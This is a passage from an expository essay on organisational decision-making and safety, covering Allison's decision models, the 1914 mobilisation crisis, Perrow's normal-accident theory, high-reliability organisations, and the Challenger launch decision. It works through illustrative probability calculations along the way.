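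Allison's conclusion about deterrence is more important for this subject than the missile sites. A nuclear attack, if one ever happens, will consist of the members of a missile unit firing their rockets. He thought that, except where one side could disarm the other with a single blow, the probability of an attack depended less on the balance of forces than on who was able to launch and on the procedures for putting forces on alert. The danger from these sources would remain even if Waltz were entirely right about cautious leaders.

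### The mobilisation plans of 1914

Allison's example of a leader with few options was Tsar Nicholas II, who in July 1914 could mobilise the whole Russian army or none of it. Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, and the Russian government wanted to put pressure on Austria without alarming Germany. The obvious way to do this was to mobilise only the districts facing Austria, but the generals had no workable plan for that and warned that improvising one would disrupt a general mobilisation if Germany joined in. On 30 July the tsar ordered general mobilisation.

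Germany had just as few options. Its war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready to fight, so Russian mobilisation put German generals under pressure to act quickly. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that France might stay neutral and asked to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that this was impossible because deploying an army of that size took a year to prepare.

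The political scientist Jack Levy analysed such plans in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986). He treats rigid military routines as one cause of war among several. They can prevent leaders from taking the limited step they would have preferred. They can also make a precaution provoke the other side, since mobilising for defence looks much like mobilising for attack. A plan that works only if it starts promptly also leaves very little time for diplomacy.

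Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of international politics, replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that political leaders understood what mobilisation meant. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had warned Russia on 29 July that further mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, pressed the tsar to mobilise because he had come to believe war was unavoidable. In Trachtenberg's view, these men were still in control when they decided to go ahead, and they knew that the generals' timetables led to war.

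His evidence is strong against the claim that routines took the statesmen by surprise, but weaker against the claim that routines limited what they could do. In expected-utility terms, the tsar may have judged the outcomes and their probabilities sensibly, but his generals' earlier work had determined which options he could compare, and he might have chosen a third if he had had one. The statesmen were also not equally well informed. By some accounts, Bethmann learned only on 31 July that the German plan required the army to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days.

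### A stronger rational actor

Allison's comparison of the models is fair only if he presents each at its best, and Bendor and Hammond argue that he does not do this for Model I. His rational actor seems to pursue one main goal, chooses once and faces no uncertainty. Allison asked which goal best explained the Soviet missiles, and concluded that defending Cuba might have been a side benefit but not the main purpose. But a rational government can have several goals. It might install missiles mainly to correct the nuclear balance, yet be less willing to do so if the move put Cuba in more danger.

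The more serious omission is the opponent. In 1962 each government's best move depended on what the other would do, which is a problem for game theory and not for a single decision-maker weighing a list. Bendor and Hammond illustrate this with a small game in which the United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba and the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. They give the United States these payoffs:

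| | Soviet Union installs missiles | Soviet Union holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Close inspection** | 1 | −1 |
| **Casual inspection** | −1 | 2 |

If the Soviets install missiles, the Americans want to inspect closely. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets prefer not to install missiles. Close inspection is then a waste of money, and once the Americans stop inspecting closely, the Soviets want to install missiles again. No pair of fixed choices is stable. When neither side can see the other's move in advance, the only equilibrium is for each to choose at random with the right probabilities.

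The Soviet probability, p, must make the Americans indifferent between close and casual inspection. Close inspection is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and casual inspection is worth −p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 3p. These are equal when p = 0.6. An observer who watched this game over several rounds would see missiles appear and disappear for no visible reason, and might blame confusion in the Soviet bureaucracy, even though both governments were calculating perfectly.

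Rational players can also reach a result that all of them dislike, as the competing AI teams did in the model of Armstrong and his colleagues. So a bad or erratic outcome is not evidence that routines determined what an organisation did. Bendor and Hammond think many readers of *Essence of Decision* had no basis for believing that it had shown the rational-actor model to be inadequate, because Allison tested his new models against a baseline that was "almost destined to fail". They acknowledge that when he wrote, game theorists had few tools for handling uncertainty about an opponent's motives.

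### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Bendor and Hammond also attack the logic of Model II. Allison reasons that people with limited attention use simple rules, and that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour. The second step does not follow. Take an agency that sets a figure each year, as a fraction between 0 and 1, from last year's figure x by the rule

next year's figure = 3.7 × x × (1 − x)

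If the agency starts at 0.4, its next six yearly figures are 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44, 0.91 and 0.29. The rule has no random element and a clerk could apply it, but anyone who used each year's figure to predict the next would be badly wrong every time.

Their example of learning by experience is closer to ordinary management. An administrator has two methods, with illustrative success rates of 90 and 80 per cent. After a success she becomes more likely to use the same method again, and after a failure less likely. An expected-utility maximiser who knew the odds would predictably use the better method every time. If the administrator adjusts at the same rate after success and failure, she never settles on one method, and in the long run she uses the better one only two-thirds of the time.

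Complexity can also come from the situations rules apply to, or from the way rules combine. A disaster-relief agency may have a drill for everything, but nobody can predict what it will be doing next month without knowing where the next flood will be. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, but no player will ever exhaust the possible games. A defence department that always spends a tenth of its budget on research will keep acquiring new weapons, each with new procedures.

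Large organisations also have so many rules that several may apply at once, and the conditions for using them are often vague. Bendor and Hammond give the example of a judge, who is bound by precedent but can often choose among precedents. They argue that the test of a routine-based explanation is whether anyone could have predicted which rule the organisation would apply. The abundance of rules exposes Model II to the same complaint as the rational-actor model, that it can explain any action after the fact. An economist can always find an incentive that accounts for what a crew did before an accident, and an investigator with a long enough manual can find a procedure that does the same.

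Bendor and Hammond use these examples to make a logical point and do not claim that any real agency follows these rules. Some organisations may still be predictable. A unit that repeats one fixed drill in a protected setting, as missile crews do in training, nearly meets the conditions under which simple rules produce simple behaviour. Prediction becomes harder when several units act at once and respond to one another.

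### Bargaining, and the revised edition

Model III has different weaknesses. Allison assumed that a president must bargain with members of his own administration. Bendor and Hammond argue that, because he appoints them and can dismiss them, he has to bargain mainly when they have allies elsewhere, such as in Congress, and he lacks enough support of his own. Officials who want the same thing may also argue fiercely about what will work. Model III includes so many influences, down to each official's personality, that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

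Allison also did not separate Models II and III cleanly. Some of his descriptions of Model II involve organisations fighting over territory, which sounds like the bargaining in Model III. Bendor and Hammond suggest also studying units that share a goal but have trouble coordinating, like the two department heads at the chemical plant who both chose Monday to service their generators. Perfectly rational people can have this trouble if each sees a different part of the situation.

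For the revised edition of *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow, 1999), Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow rewrote most of the text and drew on newly released Soviet and American records. They acknowledged that the new evidence showed some of the original explanations were wrong and others insufficient. They added game theory to Model I and revised Model II to emphasise that organisations "first enlarge and then constrain capabilities".

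In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein (2000) granted that Allison's book had been influential, but argued that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. The change to Model II partly answers Bendor and Hammond's complaint that Allison saw mainly the harm that routines do. It also makes the model harder to test, because an analyst can now use routines to explain both good and bad performance, unless he can say beforehand which to expect.

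### Are routines rational after all?

Defenders of the rational-actor assumption can accept nearly everything Allison says about routines and still deny that it counts against their view. Routines save time and let many people act together without discussion, so an operator that weighed benefits against drawbacks would adopt many of them.

Herbert Simon, whose work inspired Model II, held something like this view. In a passage that Bendor and Hammond quote from his *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he argues that habit frees people to attend to what is new in a situation, which is why fire companies drill. He also thought that organisations let their members come closer to full rationality than anyone could alone. Bendor and Hammond argue that Simon and Allison disagree because Simon compared an organisation that has routines with an unaided person of limited ability, whereas Allison seems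 to have compared it with a perfectly rational one. Bendor and Hammond ask how the United States could have blockaded Cuba if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot.

An organisation can also be more reliable than its parts. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work independently on a key component. If each of n teams has a probability p of finishing on time, the probability that at least one does is

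1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four teams each have an even chance of success, the navy has about a 94 per cent chance of having the component. This figure assumes that the teams fail independently, which depends on how well someone has designed the organisation.

It can be rational to have routines even when following a particular one on a given occasion is not. For example, a control room might have a procedure for resetting an alarm. Following it saves $1,000 of an engineer's time when the alarm is harmless, but costs $1 million when the alarm signals a fault that the procedure doesn't fit. If one alarm in 10,000 signals such a fault, the procedure saves about $900 per alarm on average. If new equipment raises that to one in 500, the procedure loses about $1,000 per alarm.

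The crew would have trouble noticing the change, because even at the higher rate there is an 82 per cent chance that the next hundred alarms will all be harmless. The procedure saves time because nobody stops to think about whether to use it, but this also means that nobody has an occasion to reconsider it. A rational operator would foresee this and pay for a regular review, or train the crew to recognise an alarm that doesn't fit the usual pattern. An operator that does neither is following an old routine for reasons that date from before the change.

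The defence therefore works best for frequent tasks in stable conditions, where people soon see the results of a bad procedure and have the authority to change it, and works badly for rare or new situations. Allison observed that the US Air Force's tactical command designed its planes and trained its pilots for combat with enemy aircraft. It was more likely to have to support ground troops in limited wars such as Vietnam, but this had little effect on its preparations. The air force may have had its own reasons for preferring air combat, but an analyst who explains the routine that way has given up the claim that it served the country's goals.

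The German war plan is a harder case. Moving a mass army by rail took thousands of trains on a fixed timetable, and improvising would have caused chaos, so it made sense to settle the details in advance. Moltke's staff had kept an alternative plan for a mainly eastern deployment, but stopped updating it in 1913. This saved work every year but left the Kaiser without the option he asked for on 1 August 1914. A historian could call the saving rational only with evidence that the staff had weighed the loss of that option, and that the Kaiser, whose option it was, had known about the loss.

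## The dispute over whether complex systems can be run safely

A procedure can mislead a crew when it doesn't fit the fault, as in the control-room alarm example. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems this is bound to happen eventually, however good the procedures and however careful the people following them. Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous systems every day with hardly any serious accidents, and set out to learn how.

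### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article on the theory he set out in a 1984 book, starts from the premise that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. Engineers know this, so they add alarms, backups and spare capacity. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no manual or training covered. The combination gets past the safeguards and baffles the crew. Perrow calls the result a normal accident because the possibility is inherent in the system and nobody can remove it by trying harder, not because such accidents are common.

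Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways people did not plan or cannot see. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can upset the earlier one. In contrast, a breakdown in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

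The other property is tight coupling, in which a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. A tightly coupled process can't be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, and only substitutes designed in advance will work. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can wait a week.

Perrow combines the two properties to sort systems into four groups:

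| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expects normal accidents where complex interactions and tight coupling occur together. By contrast, a dam failure can be disastrous and may be impossible to stop once it starts, but engineers can understand what is happening.

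Testing can't find every dangerous combination of parts in advance because there are too many combinations to check. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 41 billion sets of four, and almost all of them are harmless.

Perrow also thinks that complex, tightly coupled systems need two opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But because the system is complex, decisions should be left to the operators, who are closest to any strange readings. He thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to do both at once.

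### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and valves that somebody had left shut blocked the backup supply. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down. The relief valve then failed to close, and cooling water began to escape.

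The control room received a signal that the system had ordered the valve to close. According to the textbook chapter *The start of modern human factors*, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

Within minutes, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. A full pressurizer normally means that the reactor has plenty of water, but it is also dangerous, because without a cushion of steam at the top of the tank the plant can't absorb a surge in pressure. When the level rose almost to the top, the operators stopped the emergency pumps. Devanney's *A Little Background* explains that their training had taught them to do this.

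In fact the reactor was short of water. Steam was forming elsewhere in the cooling system, and the pressurizer stayed full while the rest of the system drained. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that at one stage more than 800 gallons a minute were leaving the system and only 50 were entering it. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived in the control room saw what was wrong. More than half the core melted, and Perrow believes all of it could have melted if the newcomer had not been there.

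The operators interpreted their instruments sensibly, up to a point. Devanney notes that the simulator could not produce a full pressurizer together with very low pressure, and Perrow says the plant's designers hadn't thought of this combination either. The Union of Concerned Scientists is more critical, saying the operators fixated on the water level and discounted many warning signs. Pressure kept falling, for example, and the tank that caught water from the relief valve filled until its own valve opened about 15 minutes into the accident. The operators therefore had much of the information they needed but didn't understand the plant well enough to make sense of it.

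An engineer can also explain the accident by ordinary faults. Rosztoczy, in *Root Causes of the Three Mile Island Accident*, asks why the valve failed to close. He argues that designers must identify any part with both an operating function and a safety function and make it reliable in both. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and writes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Better managers might well have prevented this one. But Perrow claims that even a plant they ran would eventually have had some other accident, and a single accident can't show whether he is right.

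### What Sagan added

Perrow's theory was mainly about the structure of systems. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan applied it to the US military. He searched formerly classified archives for accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons, including those during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He added bounded rationality and conflicting interests, which are features of the organisations themselves, to Perrow's complexity and tight coupling.

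Because of bounded rationality, luck partly determines whether a problem reaches somebody who can solve it, especially when staff come and go. Interests also conflict, because the organisations that run nuclear forces, and the groups inside them, have their own goals. In Perrow's summary of Sagan's findings, safety lost out to group interests, production pressures and "macho" values.

The same interests limit what an organisation learns from a near miss. The people who know most about it are often those a full report would hurt, much like the engineer who kept quiet about a flaw to protect her bonus. If a report is filed, a commander may find it easier to blame one airman than to admit that the procedure was bad. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995), Sagan names parochial interests as one of three limits on nuclear safety, alongside tight coupling and the hidden faults that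 backup devices can introduce.

Secrecy makes learning harder still. When a military command classifies a report, units elsewhere can't learn from it and outsiders can't challenge its conclusions. Sagan's research revealed a number of previously unknown near-accidents. His chapter *More Will Be Worse* describes nuclear states that are reluctant to discuss such matters with the United States because they fear exposing their weaknesses.

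Investigators can draw the wrong lesson from an accident even when the investigation is open. Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame A and B. They don't visit the plants that had both conditions and no accident, so they miss the role of a third condition, C. Hindsight also changes how inspectors judge a plant. Federal inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a gas leak. Afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

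Sagan's additions bring the theory closer to the rational-actor view. In Perrow's pure case, nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Sagan adds that people may have good reasons of their own to leave a danger alone, and that the organisation fails to learn because they act on those reasons.

### Why backups disappoint

The usual protection against an unreliable safeguard is a second one. If one safeguard fails 1 time in 100, and another fails equally often for unrelated reasons, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But suppose that 10 per cent of failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a wrong instruction to both crews. The probability that both fail is then

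0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081

or about 1 in 925. The pair is nearly eleven times as likely to fail as its designer thought, and almost all the risk comes from common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that people thought were independent. A third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. It ought to reduce the risk to one in a million, but the shared cause will still disable all three 1 time in 1,000. Cutting the share of common causes from 10 to 5 per cent does more, because it reduces the risk for two safeguards to about 1 in 1,700.

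Shared causes of failure can be very hard to spot. The US early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland covered an important route for Soviet missiles, and if it stopped reporting, commanders needed to know whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. The air force therefore kept a B-52 bomber flying above the base to check. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) recounts from Sagan's book that the bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, and they might have concluded that the base had been attacked.

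A safety device can also create a new hazard. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where designers had added a piece of zirconium as a safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

People may also take less care when they count on a backup. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 1 fault in 100. Her company hires a second inspector to check the same parts, and each relaxes because the other will probably catch what she misses. If each now misses 1 fault in 10, together they miss 1 in 100, and the company is paying two inspectors for the protection it had with one. Each inspector may be behaving rationally, since extra care takes effort and usually makes no difference.

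Sagan's own article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied this reasoning to the guards whom US officials wanted to add at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In one of his models, a single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on that assumption. He supposed instead that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness to 85 per cent of what it was. Their assumptions give these chances that at least one guard succeeds:

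| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn considers his version more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't expect the guards to become useless. He adds that having more guards can improve performance. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a bigger force might stay and fight. No public data show how strong these effects are, though Bunn suggests that mock attacks could provide some. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but the simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions.

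Sagan uses the term overcompensation for taking bigger risks because a backup exists. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber O-ring to seal each joint in its booster rockets if the first one failed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the spare ring helped convince officials that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather. When the first ring failed, it caused the second to fail too.

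### The case for high-reliability organisations

Backups seem to work much better on an aircraft carrier. One officer compared carrier flying to running an airport with a single short, rocking runway that is slippery with salt water and oil, with live bombs lying around and a crew of 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen a plane close up. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent long periods aboard two US carriers to learn why they didn't have constant disasters, and reported their findings in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They were also studying air traffic control and a Californian utility's electricity grid.

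They calculated how often the crew of the USS Enterprise had set its arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing plane. Four engines control the cables, and the crew must set each one for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. By April 1987 planes had made 250,000 of these landings on the ship, which required about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors in the whole US fleet over 20 years. Crews don't record errors that somebody corrects in time, so these figures show how well the checks work rather than how rarely people make mistakes.

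The Navy deliberately kept the checks independent. The four engines are in different compartments, and separate teams set them by hand. Only the control tower can make a mistake that affects all four, and it has further checks of its own. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening while the teams report their settings. Experienced sailors listen for anything that departs from the usual pattern, though the talk sounds like chatter to an outsider.

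Rochlin and colleagues were surprised to find that, despite the ship's strict hierarchy, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has a duty to stop operations if he sees a danger. His superiors don't punish him if he is wrong, and often praise him in public if he is right. Suppose a needless halt costs $10,000 and an accident costs $50 million. Halting is then worthwhile whenever it would remove more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident, so most justified halts will look unnecessary afterwards. A sailor who expected punishment for a false alarm would wait until he was nearly certain.

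This arrangement is a partial answer to Perrow's doubt that an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once. The crew follow the chain of command for some purposes and work as near-equals for others, switching between the two as circumstances change.

The researchers also saw an advantage in the Navy's rapid turnover of staff, even though it would seem to make the ship more dangerous. Almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. Newcomers question old habits, veterans defend them, and nearly everyone is teaching somebody else, so the crew keep re-examining procedures that a more settled workforce would take for granted. Air traffic control has a steadier workforce and relies more on long training and wide safety margins, such as the rule that keeps aircraft five miles apart.

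The organisation theorist Karl Weick and his co-authors turned such observations into a more general account. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, attribute reliability to "collective mindfulness", a shared habit of noticing trouble early. They list five practices that sustain it:

- People treat small failures as signs of larger ones.
- They resist simple explanations for odd events.
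- They keep close track of the work as it happens.
- They prepare to recover from mistakes as well as to prevent them.
- They let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever that person's rank.

### Were these organisations as complex as they looked?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-authors first object that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning people nearby.

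A system can also fail when every part has done its job. As NASA's Mars Polar Lander descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, as engineers would have expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs, software and engines had all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact, so more reliable parts or more obedient operators would not have prevented the crash.

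Leveson and colleagues also deny that the celebrated organisations were tightly coupled. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good record of these organisations supports Perrow, who expected loosely coupled systems to be safer.

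Even the junior sailor's right to stop a landing depends on unusual conditions. He can only order a halt, and at sea a halt is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing to avoid one danger may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway. The pilot and any single controller may know too little to prevent that, and the remedy is a better layout or better procedures for the whole airport.

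The choice of cases is another weakness. The researchers picked organisations with good records and described what they had in common, but organisations with bad records might have had the same features. Dulac and colleagues add that a definition proposed by Karlene Roberts was far too easy to meet. Under it, an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. A hazardous plant that could fail at any second would meet that standard within a day, so it could have an accident every day and still qualify. They also say that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

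*Organizing for Reliability*, a later volume from the same school of researchers, acknowledges that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations and did not necessarily represent the whole. A culture of reliability can also break down quickly. An article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), describes how this happened within hours on the submarine USS Greeneville, where sailors failed to question their captain's actions although their jobs required it.

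These criticisms weaken the claim that the carriers disprove Perrow, but much of the research still holds. The crews did catch errors that would otherwise have destroyed aircraft, and the independence of their checks is a good explanation of how they did so. It remains doubtful whether the same methods would work in an organisation that is still learning how its technology behaves and would lose money every time it stopped.

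### What could count against Perrow?

Perrow's critics say his theory can't predict which industries will have accidents. Leveson and colleagues point out that he put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous group, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and airliners had a very low accident rate. Oil refineries and mines, which they place in or near his safer groups, have had many accidents.

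Perrow can reply that he never expected normal accidents to be frequent, and that most accidents in any industry have simpler causes. He adds that a catastrophe needs bad luck as well as a failure. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have done as much harm. They lacked the other conditions for a disaster, such as an unfavourable wind or a crowded neighbourhood that had no warning.

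But this reply leaves very little that could prove Perrow wrong. A long record without accidents fits his theory because normal accidents are rare, and an accident with an obvious cause doesn't count as a normal accident. Perrow excludes Bhopal and Chernobyl because, in his view, people made large, avoidable mistakes. Rochlin and colleagues, who knew his work well, thought both met his criteria. If informed readers disagree about which accidents count, the number of normal accidents can't be evidence for either side.

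In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it had accidents. A fair test would measure both properties from each plant's design before anyone looked at its accident record. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker did something like this for chemical plants in 1999 and that their results supported him. This is a better kind of evidence than another case study, though it covers only one industry.

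Leveson and colleagues also reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable in such systems. They argue that he reached it by treating backups, which add complexity, as the main way to make a system safer. Designers can instead remove a hazardous material, separate parts that don't need to be connected, or give plugs different shapes so that nobody can connect the wrong ones. Some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, work even if nobody predicted what would go wrong.

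The two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. Perrow also wants designers to separate dangerous parts, and asks why power companies store spent nuclear fuel on top of reactors when they have no engineering reason to. He also changed his mind about some systems. The computer failures caused by the date change in 2000 stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

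Near misses alone don't settle the dispute. Leveson and colleagues observe that one reader can take Sagan's collection of them as proof of luck and another as proof of strong defences. According to Perrow, Sagan compared how well each theory explained his cases and found the high-reliability account inadequate. For any single case, it is most useful to ask how many safeguards were left when the trouble stopped and whether the same cause could have disabled them too.

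### Where careful choice is possible

In Perrow's pure case, careful people run a system that nobody fully understands. The threat of heavier penalties would not help them foresee the combination of failures that causes an accident. But somebody chose to build the system. Perrow writes that American power companies took a small reactor design from the nuclear navy and enlarged it to an unsafe size because bigger plants were more economical. Canadian reactors were reportedly safer but less efficient.

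Owners who make such choices may be calculating well, particularly if the public will bear much of the cost of an accident. Perrow therefore recommends making risk expensive for operators and shrinking or closing the most dangerous systems. His remedy depends on owners behaving as the rational-actor view predicts when they decide what to build.

High-reliability researchers are more hopeful about what happens after that decision. Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations*, says they believe that a well-designed organisation can be "significantly more rational and effective than can individuals", though they don't imagine that people are perfectly rational. This is close to Herbert Simon's view. A sailor with two seconds to think can't work out the best course for the whole ship, but he can still choose well because the Navy has given him a simple choice, a safe option and no reason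 to fear using it.

Keeping that choice open costs money, and people far from the flight deck decide whether to spend it. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose training the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, which visibly increased the risks to people and equipment. They succeeded, so a budget officer who looked only at the result would have concluded that cutting the two weeks had done no harm.

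## The view that organisations drift into danger without choosing it

After one carrier had coped with two weeks less training, a budget officer could have made the shorter course standard, and a successor could have shortened it again. Because each step is small, an organisation can reach a level of danger that nobody in it chose. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for this kind of drift, in which people get used to departing from a safety standard because nothing bad happens when they do.

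### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had got past both O-rings in a joint of one booster rocket.

Diane Vaughan had been looking for an organisation that broke its own rules, and NASA, the US space agency, seemed to be one. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report on the accident made it look as if "amoral, calculating managers" had been in charge. She changed her mind when she read the documents behind the report. She concluded that the presidential commission that wrote it had misread how NASA's managers made decisions because it had not understood the language they used. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) follows those decisions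 over several years.

The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, and engineers could discover the damage only after a flight. They would work out a cause and make a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle would fly without trouble until the damage appeared again. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the second O-ring in the joint stopped the gas each time. NASA therefore waived its requirements for the seals instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. The erosion was worse on later flights, but the joint had still not failed, so NASA accepted that too.

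In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that the formal reviews before each flight had gradually become less strict. People often argued that a risk was safe to take because an earlier flight had survived it. On one flight, an O-ring had eroded to a depth of a third of its radius. Because a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

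Feynman found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines. At first, NASA would approve an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. Then turbine blades began to crack, in the earliest case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, not half of that. Some people also argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke, which treated cracking as a maintenance problem rather than a safety problem. This evidence is less likely to reflect the hindsight that Perrow warned about, because the engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

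On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). The forecast was for temperatures below freezing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof had by then shifted from people who wanted to fly to people who wanted a delay, who now had to show that the flight was unsafe. The engineers had too little data from cold launches to do that. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F (2°C).

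Vaughan adds two conditions that made the drift possible. One is a culture of production, in which tight schedules and budgets led both engineers and managers to routinely trade safety against cost. The other is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and reporting lines caused safety information to be lost, though nobody meant to hide it. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* gives an example of how a warning can weaken as it passes through an organisation. The advice not to launch below 53°F became the remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

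### What 24 safe flights can show

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident. A defender of the rational-actor assumption might say that NASA was simply learning from success, but the strength of that defence depends on how much anyone could learn from 24 flights.

If the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight is p, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is (1 − p)²⁴. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

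p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 12 per cent per flight. At any higher rate, NASA would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of such a good record. The record was consistent with losing one shuttle in every ten flights.

Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure to the same 95 per cent standard.

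The 24 flights were little help in choosing between the two estimates. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent on the engineers' estimate and almost 100 per cent on the managers'. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely before the flights should have been only 56 per cent confident in the managers' estimate after them. Other rockets were a better guide. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate for a single rocket just below 1 in 100, and the shuttle used two.

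In any case, some of the flights had not gone as planned. Suppose, with invented figures, that designers expect the first O-ring to suffer damage on 1 flight in 1,000, and the second to fail 1 time in 100 when needed. The risk per flight is then 1 in 100,000. After 24 flights, the first O-ring has suffered damage six times, and the second has held every time. Damage now seems to happen on 1 flight in 4, so even if the designers trust the second O-ring as much as before, their estimate of the risk should rise 250-fold, to about 1 in 400. The second O-ring's six successes are also weak evidence that it is reliable, since they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

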